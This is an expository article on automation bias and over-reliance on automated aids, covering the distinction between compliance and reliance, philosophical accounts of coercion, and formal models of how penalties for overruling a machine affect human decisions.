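# Coercion, compliance and over-reliance on automated systems

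## What compliance, reliance and pressure mean when people work with machines

An automated aid is a system that detects, diagnoses or recommends while a person keeps some part in the decision. Examples include smoke alarms and AI models that score loan applications. People sometimes follow such aids when they should not. Psychologists and engineers have studied this since at least the early 1990s, at first mostly among pilots and later among doctors, officials and office workers. They usually call it over-reliance or automation bias, terms that suggest the person has misjudged the machine. But some people see that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway because refusing would have bad consequences for them.

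Suppose a clerk in a council office decides claims for emergency rent support, using software that gives each claim a fraud score. The software gives an honest claimant a high score because it has merged her record with that of another woman of the same name, and the clerk refuses the claim. The clerk may never have opened the file, since the scores are usually right and she had other work. She may have opened it, noticed two dates of birth, and decided that the software must have detected something she had missed. Or she may have seen the error and refused the claim anyway, because her manager counts how often each clerk overrules the score and includes the count in her annual review. In all three cases, the office log would show the same high score and refused claim.

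The clerk who leaves the file shut shows something close to what researchers call automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant. The clerk who lets the score outweigh two dates of birth shows automation bias, which means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The two overlap, since a clerk who leaves the file shut has also let the score replace a search. The clerk who is thinking of her annual review is instead under pressure to comply, which means someone has attached rewards to agreeing with the system or penalties to departing from it. Training her to read files more carefully would not help, because she has already read this one correctly.

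### Alerts, silence and two kinds of error

Compliance means acting as an automated aid directs when it raises an alert or gives a recommendation, as when someone leaves the kitchen because the smoke alarm sounds. In research on alarms, reliance means not acting or checking while the aid is silent, as when someone goes upstairs with a pan on the stove because the smoke alarm is quiet. The warnings researcher Joachim Meyer first suggested the distinction after an experiment on visual detection, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, and developed it in a later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

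Compliance and reliance are only partly independent. In *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) varied an alert's predictive values, the chance that an alert is right and the chance that silence is right. Compliance did not depend on how trustworthy the silence was, but reliance depended on how trustworthy both the silence and the alerts were. So a smoke alarm that often goes off when someone makes toast affects both how people respond when it sounds and how far they relax when it is quiet.

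Writers on AI advice use "reliance" more loosely, to mean depending on the aid's output in general. A model that scores every claim is never silent, so the narrower sense rarely applies. Over-reliance is then following the aid when it is wrong and the person could have done better without it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a sign saying that the road is closed. A driver who follows a wrong instruction in thick fog, with no sign and no map, is not over-relying, because she had nothing better to go on. Under-reliance is rejecting the aid when it is right and the person is wrong, as when a driver dismisses a correct warning of a traffic jam and sits in it for an hour. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats both as forms of miscalibrated trust, which is already a theory about the cause. The definitions mention only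 what the person did and whether she could have done better, so the clerk over-relies even when she does not trust the software at all.

Researchers also sort errors by whether the aid prompted them. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no prompt, as when the oil warning light stays off and the driver carries on even though the gauge shows low pressure. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, as when the light comes on by mistake and the driver pulls over on the motorway even though the gauge reads normal. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, the psychologist Linda Skitka defines a commission error as following the aid either without checking it against other information, as with the unopened file, or despite other information that contradicts it, as with the two dates of birth.

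In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the relation between people and automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. It commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Newer research on "algorithm aversion" describes a similar pattern, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err even though it still outperforms them. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine doesn't. Abuse can in turn encourage misuse and disuse.

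The council clerk who fears her review is hard to place in this scheme. Her conduct looks like misuse, but the people who designed her job caused it, which makes it closer to abuse. "Use" also covers only voluntary choices, and a choice made under threat of a penalty may not be voluntary.

### Three proposed causes

Researchers usually offer three explanations for automation bias. The first is that people save effort. Psychologists use the term "cognitive miser" for someone who gives a decision no more thought than it seems to need. A clerk whose checks nearly always confirm the score soon stops thinking that checking is worth the time. The second explanation is that people believe the machine is better than they are. The third is diffusion of responsibility. People tend to work less hard at a task when others share it, and researchers suggest that they treat the aid as a colleague who has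 taken over the monitoring.

Skitka's report offers some support for the explanations based on belief and on responsibility. Among 39 students who did a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid, those who said the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, as did those who said it let them off-load responsibility. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66. But the students filled in the questionnaire after the task, so they may well have described the aid in ways that justified having followed it.

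Diffusion of responsibility and pressure work in opposite ways, though they sound a little alike. Diffusion of responsibility makes a clerk feel that she no longer has to answer for the outcome, whereas a clerk under pressure knows that she will have to answer for it as soon as she disagrees with the score.

### Excess trust, a shortcut or deference

Researchers disagree about what automation bias is. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s, defined it as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking information. Others attribute it to overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. The philosophers Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call these the cognitive-heuristic account and the overtrust account in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

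Skitka tested whether people who commit commission errors notice contrary evidence and discount it, or fail to look at it. She asked 70 students to imagine a cockpit in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other, and she told them how reliable each source was. If people discount contrary evidence they have noticed, the students should have favoured the computer. On average they favoured neither source, and they mostly followed whichever was more reliable. Two further studies, about an overheating car and a nuclear plant, also found no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who commit commission errors have failed to look at the contrary evidence.

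The inference seems premature. The scenarios gave the reliability of each source, so a belief that computers are superior could hardly affect people's judgments. An overtrust theorist would expect people to trust a machine too much when they have to guess how good it is, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

The two accounts are less clearly rivals than their labels suggest. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), as holding that overtrust induces both complacency and automation bias. Its abstract, however, gives the central role to attention and treats the two phenomena as overlapping. Romeo and Conti report that the literature is still divided on whether they are distinct, and use the terms interchangeably for simplicity. That is reasonable in a review, but it loses the distinction between a clerk who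 did not check and one who checked but still deferred to the machine.

Jovchevski and colleagues base their proposal on that difference. Weak automation bias is following the aid without trying to check it, which they regard as a kind of negligence. Strong automation bias is following the aid after attending to evidence against it. They call this epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more authoritative than one's own simply because of its source. Their leading example is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

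Deferring to an AI need not be a sign of bias. It may be rational for an expert who is unsure of her estimate and has seen the AI do well. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is calibrated when it matches the system's real capabilities, whatever the user's confidence in herself, and that we can check this by looking at results. This test does not quite work for the pathologists, because someone who rightly trusts an aid that is more accurate than she is on average will still sometimes replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. The 38 spoiled estimates therefore mix overtrust with bad luck, and the experiment as Jovchevski and colleagues describe it gives no way to tell how much of each there was.

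Their other example is better. A loan officer judges an applicant with an irregular income to be probably creditworthy, but without much confidence. The AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the data behind the system includes few gig workers, but he defers anyway, citing his good experience with the system in general. He let a general impression override a specific reason to distrust the AI, which does look like bias, even though he was unsure of his own judgment. They also cite a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to refuse cooperation, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same advice made no significant difference when it was attributed to a human expert. That result is hard to explain as a failure to check the advice.

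Both forms of the bias require that the person could have found the contrary evidence with reasonable effort. If her employer allows forty seconds for each file, her acceptance of the score is not automation bias on this account, because she had no practical access to that evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the point to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to list potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved targets after a few seconds each. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system.

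They treat institutional pressure separately for a similar reason. People under this pressure defer to automated systems, but not because they trust them too much. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their decisions. In the United States, physicians who prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, which scores patients' risk from drugs such as opioids, may be flagged as overprescribers, which could put their reputations and even their licences at risk.

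### When pressure becomes coercion

Most modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another out of an action when he aims to prevent it and announces a consequence that would make it less attractive, and the other person believes him and holds back partly to avoid that consequence. The manager who includes overrides in the annual review can meet all of these conditions.

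An offer of money could meet these conditions too, so an account of coercion has to distinguish threats from offers. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if she does not comply, and an offer proposes to make her better off if she does. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Nozick used two, what would normally happen and what morality requires. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. When the baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave naturally prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

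Pay can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the council pays £50 a month to clerks who agree with the score at least 95% of the time. This is an offer if the money is new. But if every clerk has always received the £50, the same rule is a threat by the standard of what normally happens, because clerks who agree less often lose money they would normally get.

Many philosophers hold that not every threat is coercive. Kiener contrasts an employer who threatens to fire a worker for neglecting her duties with one who threatens to fire her unless she sleeps with him. On "moralised" views, only the second threat is coercive, because it is illegitimate. Non-moralised views also count legitimate threats, such as a police officer's order to drop a gun or be shot. If applying the score is simply the clerk's job, then on a moralised view the penalty may be no more than ordinary management. But if the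 law requires her to judge each claim herself, the manager is punishing her for doing her duty, and the charge of coercion is much easier to make.

Calling a reward coercive is more contentious, because an offer normally adds to a person's options. Joel Feinberg thought that an offer could coerce when refusing it would have an unacceptable consequence. His example is a rich man who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a test based on felt pressure also makes extremely tempting offers coercive. David Zimmerman proposed a narrower test, on which an offer coerces if the person making it is also keeping the recipient from something better. An employer on an island who pays a pittance and prevents anyone from building a boat would meet this test. *Coercive Wage Offers*, another encyclopedia entry,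 reports Lawrence Alexander's objection that the test makes every wage offer coercive, since employers could always hand over all their capital for nothing and workers would prefer that.

In the island case, stopping the boats is perhaps best seen as coercion and the low wage as exploitation. On that reading, a bonus for agreeing with a fraud score would be coercive only if something else constrained the clerk, such as a threat attached to the offer (philosophers call the combination a "throffer"). "Pressure to comply" is the safer term for most workplaces because it covers both bonuses and penalties without settling whether a bonus can be coercive.

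According to Kiener, almost all theorists hold that only a person or group can coerce. Software that locks the clerk's screen until she has typed three paragraphs of reasons puts pressure on her, but the coercer, if there is one, is whoever set it up that way. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) objects to defining coercion by pressure on the will. He focuses instead on the power some people have to enforce their decisions on others, typically by force or the threat of it, and a poor annual review doesn't fit that model well.

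The other condition is that the threat succeeds. For Nozick and most who followed him, a person is coerced only if the threat is part of the reason they give in. A clerk who never opened the file has not been coerced, even though she faces the same penalty as a colleague who saw the mistake and kept quiet. Other philosophers count the attempt as coercive whether or not it works. On either view, a penalty in the staff handbook shows at most that someone tried to coerce the staff. To learn whether it changed a clerk's decision, one would have to know what she believed about the claim and what she would have done if overruling the score had no bad consequences for her.

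## Models of when following a machine pays, and how penalties change the answer

A formal model of advice-taking separates a person's beliefs about a machine from what she stands to gain or lose by following it. A modeller can therefore add a penalty for overruling the machine without changing the person's beliefs, and work out what she would do. In several such models, people follow advice that is worse than their own judgment even though they know exactly how good it is.

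### What an alert is worth

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) summarises Meyer's 2004 analysis of how an ideal user would respond to a warning system. In that analysis, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value. When a smoke alarm sounds, for example, the user should consider how often there is a fire when it sounds, not how often the house is safe when it is quiet.

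Both values depend on how common the danger is as well as on the quality of the device, and Bayes' theorem gives the relation. Suppose that 1% of claims for rent support are fraudulent, and that software flags 95% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claims. Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, which is about 16%:

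PPV = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

Only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so an unflagged claim is honest 99.95% of the time. If 20% of all claims were fraudulent, 83% of the same software's flags would be right. A clerk would clearly be misplacing trust in the software if they heard that it catches 95% of fraud and wrongly concluded that a flagged claimant is 95% likely to be a fraud.

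A 16% chance that an alert is correct may still be enough to act on. There are about 5.2 false alerts for every true one, so someone with no other evidence should act if missing a real case would be more than 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm. This is easily true of a smoke alarm, where a false alarm means a minute outside, but much harder to believe when a false alarm means refusing an honest person her rent.

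People usually have some evidence of their own. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, to work out how to combine that evidence with an alert. The user should require less evidence of danger after an alert and more when there is none. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one are equally bad. Without the software, the clerk should refuse a claim only if the evidence in the file is at least 99 times more likely to appear in a fraudulent claim than in an honest one. With the software, that threshold falls to 5.2 times after a flag and rises to about 1,900 times when there is no flag.

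The right gap between these two cutoffs depends only on how good the aid is, so Meyer and Kuchar treat a wider gap as excessive trust and a narrower one as insufficient trust. Excessive trust is most harmful when the aid is poor. An aid half as sensitive as its user can raise their combined sensitivity by only about 8%, even if she gives it exactly the right weight. If she gives it too much weight, she can do worse than she would alone.

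This way of defining trust relies on Meyer and Kuchar's assumption that the payoffs are the same whatever the aid indicates. Pressure to comply violates that assumption. Suppose a clerk who pays a fraudulent claim is reprimanded only if the software had flagged it. She should then demand even less evidence before refusing a flagged claim, although her opinion of the software has not changed. A researcher who looked only at her cutoffs would conclude that she trusted the software too much.

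### Why an accurate person might accept worse advice

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a simpler choice, in which a person either accepts an AI's recommendation or ignores it and makes the effort to solve the problem herself. Bansal and colleagues wanted to train better AI systems. They argued that a system should be most accurate in the cases where users will accept its advice, even if it makes more errors in the cases that users will solve anyway. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to explain over-reliance.

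Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right, and P_H the chance that the person is right if she solves the problem. She gains γ for a correct decision and loses β for an incorrect one. Solving the problem also costs her λ in effort. Her expected payoffs are:

Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

Solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

She should accept whenever accepting pays at least as much as solving, which simplifies to:

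P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If thinking took no effort, a person would accept only advice at least as accurate as her own judgment. Because it does take effort, she will accept less accurate advice, especially when little depends on being right.

Suppose that γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.3. The last term is then 0.15, so a person who is right 85% of the time can rationally accept advice from an AI that is right only 70% of the time. Over 100 cases, she would make 30 mistakes by accepting the advice and 15 by solving the cases herself. The 15 extra mistakes would lower her payoff by 30, because each turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. The effort of solving all 100 cases would also lower it by 30, so she does equally well either way.

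She resembles the clerk who leaves the file shut because checking isn't worth her time, not someone who overestimates the AI. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change incentives, not to train people or improve the AI's explanations. That goes a little far, since training that helped the clerk spot errors faster would lower λ.

She is also not obviously doing anything wrong. If she spends the time she saves on other claimants, accepting may be the best use of her time. But γ and β measure what a decision is worth to her, and she loses little when an honest claimant is evicted. If both were ten times as large, the bar would rise from 70% to 83.5%.

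Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for each problem that a person solves correctly on her own. The condition for accepting becomes:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The bias disappears when θ equals λ/P_H, about 0.35 in the example. The bonus has to be larger than the effort because she collects it only when she is right. A bonus of 0.6 would be too large, because she would reject advice from an AI that was 95% accurate. To set the right bonus, an employer would have to know λ and P_H for each person and kind of case. A flat bonus also encourages cheating, as when participants in Holstein and colleagues' own experiment chose to "solve" a problem and then gave the AI's answer.

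People usually check a machine's advice to some degree, rather than fully or not at all. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives advice and then decides how much information to gather for herself, weighing the quality of her decision against the cost of gathering information. Advice can lead her to investigate so much less that she makes a worse decision than she would have made without it.

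### Adding a penalty for overruling the machine

Holstein and colleagues do not include a penalty for overruling the AI, but their model is easy to extend. The extension that follows is not in their paper. Suppose that each override costs the person s, and count every problem she solves herself as an override. The penalty simply adds to the effort:

P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ + s) / (γ + β)

If s is 0.5, the last term grows from 0.15 to 0.4. The person who is right 85% of the time should now accept advice that is right only 45% of the time, which is less accurate than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

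Effort and penalties have the same effect in this formula, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at which advice she accepts. With effort at 0.8 and no penalty, the bar would also be 45%. She would also accept the same advice with effort at 0.3 and no penalty if she wrongly believed that an AI with 45% accuracy was right 70% of the time. But her employer would need a different remedy for each cause: making files quicker to check, no longer penalising overrides, or telling her the AI's true error rate.

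Counting every solved problem as an override is crude, because a person who works out the answer will often agree with the AI and pay no penalty. It is more realistic to split the choice in two. She decides whether to look into the case, at a cost of λ, and if she ends up disagreeing with the AI she decides whether to overrule it, at a cost of s. By then she has already spent the effort. On a yes-or-no question, she should overrule the AI only if her confidence that it is wrong is at least:

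1/2 + s / (2 × (γ + β))

With s at 0.5, she has to be 62.5% sure that the AI is wrong before she overrides it. With s at 2, she has to be certain, and with any larger penalty she should go along with the AI even when she is certain that it is wrong. The clerk who sees that the software has confused two women and refuses the claim anyway is in this position. The penalty also gives her less reason to open the file, since she would not act on what she found there, so pressure to comply can produce behaviour that looks just like complacency.

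### When overruling the machine makes mistakes more costly

Many penalties apply only if the person who overruled the machine turns out to be wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this situation. Its main example is a judge who decides whether to detain or release a defendant after seeing a tool's recommendation. The judge and the tool each have information the other lacks. For instance, the judge has watched the defendant answer questions in court, while the tool draws on data about many past defendants. The judge and the tool's designer want to avoid the same mistakes, but a mistake carries an extra penalty for the judge if she made it by going against the recommendation.

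Suppose that detaining someone who would have caused no trouble is a loss of 1, and that releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear is a loss of 4. If the risk of a crime or failure to appear is p, release has an expected loss of 4p and detention has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the judge should detain when p is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now add a penalty of 5 for a mistaken release when the tool recommended detention. The judge's loss from that mistake rises to 9. When the tool recommends detention, her threshold therefore falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and she detains a defendant with a 15% risk whom she would have released without the penalty.

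The 15% is the judge's estimate after she has taken the recommendation into account. Anything she learns from the tool improves her decisions, but the lower threshold separately makes them worse.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties never make people follow recommendations less often and never improve decisions by the designer's standard. Without penalties, a recommendation that the judge understands cannot make her decisions worse on average, because she can ignore it. With penalties, a tool that recommended detention at random could make them worse. It would give her no information but would still lower her threshold to 10% for every defendant it picked.

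The harm the penalty does depends on how good the tool is. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the tool each see a different clue, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Using the figures above, a judge working alone has an average loss of 0.40 per defendant. A tool that recommends detention whenever its number is above one half reduces the loss to 0.20. The penalty of 5 raises it only to 0.206, and even an infinite penalty only to 0.225. So a good tool can be well worth having even if judges are afraid to overrule it. But although the average loss changes little, the share of defendants whom the judge needlessly detains on the tool's recommendation rises from 8% to 10%.

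McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat charge for any departure from the recommendation, whether or not it leads to a mistake. In the judge's case, a flat charge of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 10%, just as the penalty of 5 does, because a 10% chance of losing 5 is the same expected loss as a certain loss of 0.5. The two differ when the judge is sure that a defendant is harmless. No penalty for mistakes, however large, would then make her detain him, but a flat charge above 1 would. A clerk whose manager counts overrides faces a flat charge, whereas a doctor who worries about being sued faces a penalty for mistakes. If people follow advice they are certain is wrong, neither trust in the machine nor fear of error can explain it.

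McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the extra penalty for mistakes may come from institutions, which investigate bad outcomes and look harder at anyone who ignored a recommendation. Institutions also tend to notice only one kind of mistake. If a judge jails a harmless defendant, nobody sees how he would have behaved if released.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, could have the same effect as a penalty. A judge who treats the recommended action as her point of comparison will feel worse about mistakes she could have avoided by following it. If she felt these losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains, her threshold after a recommendation to detain would be 10%, the same as with the penalty of 5. Loss aversion isn't pressure to comply, though, because nobody has imposed a penalty.

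There is some evidence that the institutional penalties are real in medicine. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments in the United States suggest lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for harm if the doctors rejected an AI's advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study with more than 1,300 participants, which suggested that people consider radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, says that missing an abnormality the AI detected could be worse for the radiologist than missing it with no AI involved, which is what McLaughlin and Spiess assume.

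The penalty can vary, though McLaughlin and Spiess's model treats it as fixed. In a later study by Bernstein's team, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found him at fault if he had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if he had read it twice. So a doctor may be able to reduce the penalty by putting in more effort, a trade-off the model leaves out. Jurors in the team's earlier work were also more forgiving when they knew the AI's error rates, according to Penn State. These were hypothetical cases, and real juries may decide differently.

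### Recommending less

If penalties make people follow a tool's recommendations too closely, designers can have the tool make fewer recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when mistakes made by going against a "detain" recommendation carry the penalty, the tool should recommend detention less often. Their proof covers small penalties and assumes that the judge's private information and the tool's are independent. In the example with the two clues, the best tool would recommend detention for 48.5% of defendants instead of 50%, which would hardly reduce the average loss.

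A third message, "don't know", is more useful. The tool gives it when its prediction is least certain. The judge learns that the risk is middling and can use her own judgment without contradicting the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, as long as no penalty applies after a "don't know", some way of using the three messages always does at least as well as the judge alone or the tool alone.

In the two-clue example, splitting the tool's clue into three equal ranges reduces the average loss from 0.206 to 0.136. Without a penalty, the loss would fall almost as much, from 0.200 to 0.133. The example is a good argument for a "don't know" message, but mainly because three messages carry more information than two.

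The benefit of relieving pressure is easier to isolate when the tool gives a full risk score. Hiding a score can only remove information, so it could never help a judge who faced no penalty. But a judge may read a score slightly above the cutoff as a recommendation to detain, with the usual penalty for ignoring it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding scores close to the cutoff can improve decisions, because these scores reveal the least about which choice is right. This works only if the judge takes a missing score to mean medium risk. If she suspects that the tool withholds scores for dangerous defendants, she will read a missing score as a recommendation to detain.

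The case for recommending less also assumes that the judge and the designer agree about how bad each mistake is. If the judge is too lenient by the designer's standards, a penalty for overruling the tool may improve her decisions. Managers who count overrides presumably think their staff's judgment needs this kind of correction, and the model cannot show that they are mistaken.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. They analysed the choices of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two, and it always pointed to a good option. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, the earlier lack of advice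 raised acceptance of this later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So withholding advice in some cases may change how people treat it in others, an effect that McLaughlin and Spiess do not model. Wolczynski and colleagues think that the silences spared confident people the strain of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against their own. But they had also told participants that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial, although its silences were random. Confident people may instead have concluded that such an AI was worth listening to. Participants faced no penalty for rejecting the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether silence relieves pressure to follow it.

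### How closely people fit the models

These models assume that people know a great deal. Bansal and colleagues assume that the user can trust the AI's stated confidence and is equally accurate on every case. A real clerk finds some claims harder than others and has to guess how good the software is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) drops the assumption that users know the AI's accuracy. Its users learn from outcomes how far to trust an AI, and over-reliance grows as they start using its answers without checking them. Learning will not always correct a false belief, because a clerk who has stopped opening files may never find out that she refused an honest claim.

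People also weigh evidence less well than the models require. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants generally gave too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. Some kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3, aided by red and green cues. The students would have done better by just following the cues. As in the same researchers' 2014 experiment, their reliance on the green cues also depended on how often the red ones were right, although an ideal user's reliance would not. The students earned points for being correct and lost none for disagreeing with a cue, so penalties cannot explain their errors.

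Yet people seem to respond to penalties roughly as the models predict. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared tennis officials' calls before and after players gained the right to challenge them using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" was out, the point is normally over. If it shows that a ball called "out" was in, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Officials should therefore become more reluctant to call close balls out, and they did. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points for balls up to 20 mm inside it.

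Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and the data include only 109 matches from before the change, compared with 589 after it. But officials also shifted their calls within matches, away from whichever kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed. They made every call before seeing Hawk-Eye's record, so they cannot have been deferring to it.

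## How studies measure compliance and reliance

The simplest way to measure compliance is to count how often people do what an aid tells them. But a clerk who refuses 80% of the claims her software flags may be a strict clerk who would have refused most of them anyway. Better measures compare what people do with and without the aid.

### How far an alert moves a person's cutoff

One such comparison uses signal detection theory. Researchers record two rates for each person: hits, the share of dangerous cases she correctly reports, and false alarms, the share of safe cases she reports by mistake. From these they calculate her cutoff, which is how much evidence she needs before she reports a danger:

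C = −0.5 × (z(hits) + z(false alarms))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. C is 0 for someone with no bias, negative for someone inclined to report danger and positive for someone reluctant to report it.

Suppose a clerk working alone refuses 70% of fraudulent claims and 30% of honest ones. The two z-values are 0.52 and −0.52, so her C is 0. When the software flags a claim, she refuses 90% of the fraudulent ones and 60% of the honest ones, and C falls to −0.77. When it doesn't, she refuses 45% and 8%, and C rises to 0.77. Compliance is the fall after an alert and reliance is the rise during silence:

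Compliance = C alone − C after an alert = 0.77

Reliance = C in silence − C alone = 0.77

The clerk catches more fraud after a flag, but only because she refuses more claims, both fraudulent and honest. Her sensitivity, which is z(hits) minus z(false alarms), hardly changes, from 1.05 alone to 1.03 after a flag. If her hits had gone up and her false alarms down, she would have become better at spotting fraud, which is different from compliance.

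The unaided control matters too, because without it a study could not distinguish the first clerk from a hypothetical second clerk who suspects everyone. The second clerk's cutoff is −0.77 when she works alone, −0.77 after a flag and 0.77 when there is no flag. She treats flagged and unflagged claims exactly as the first clerk does, but her compliance is zero and her reliance is 1.53.

Whether a shift is too large depends partly on how often the software's flags are correct. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the file and the software provide independent evidence, a shift of 0.77 is right for the first clerk when about 69% of flags are correct. She complies too much if only half are correct, and too little if 90% are.

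Wiczorek and colleagues used these measures in their experiment with blurred digits, which their 2014 article describes more fully. The 60 students each judged 280 images, half of which contained a 3. They gained ten points for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. They had no cues in the first and third of four blocks, which served as the control. In two groups of 15, the green "no target" cues were right 90% of the time, while the red "target" cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. In the other two groups, the red cues were right 90% of the time, and the green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time.

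Compliance did not depend on how good the green cues were. But reliance disappeared when only 75% of the red cues were correct, even though the green cues were as good as before.

Better red cues raised the aid's overall accuracy from about 81% to 92%. Better green cues raised it by the same amount but did not change compliance, which suggests that these students were not simply judging the aid as a whole. With 15 students in a group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on compliance.

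The students would have had a sensitivity of 1.93 with the poorer aids and 3.03 with the better ones if they had followed every cue. In the last block, their sensitivity was only 1.46 and 2.39. So people can show clear compliance and still give an aid too little weight.

### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching an awkward gauge, and press a key if the gauge left its safe range. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm sounded in all 40 trials with a failure, but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the last two groups which kind of mistake to expect.

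Dixon and colleagues measured compliance by how students responded to alarms. They measured reliance by how well students steered before any alarm sounded, because someone who trusts a silent alarm can attend to steering instead of checking the gauge. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even on trials when the alarm stayed silent, and detected failures less well than students who had no aid.

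Dixon and colleagues interpret the poor steering as lost reliance. They also consider whether the students were reading the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which would have been sensible because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong in 32 of them. They point out that these students still took longer to respond, but the students might have been even slower if they had not read the gauge early. A student who completely trusted the alarm's silence could therefore still score badly on this measure of reliance.

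In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons. The automation's false alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance somewhat less, while its misses reduced reliance more than compliance. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009) used a similar task and concluded that a single kind of trust could not explain people's responses to both kinds of error.

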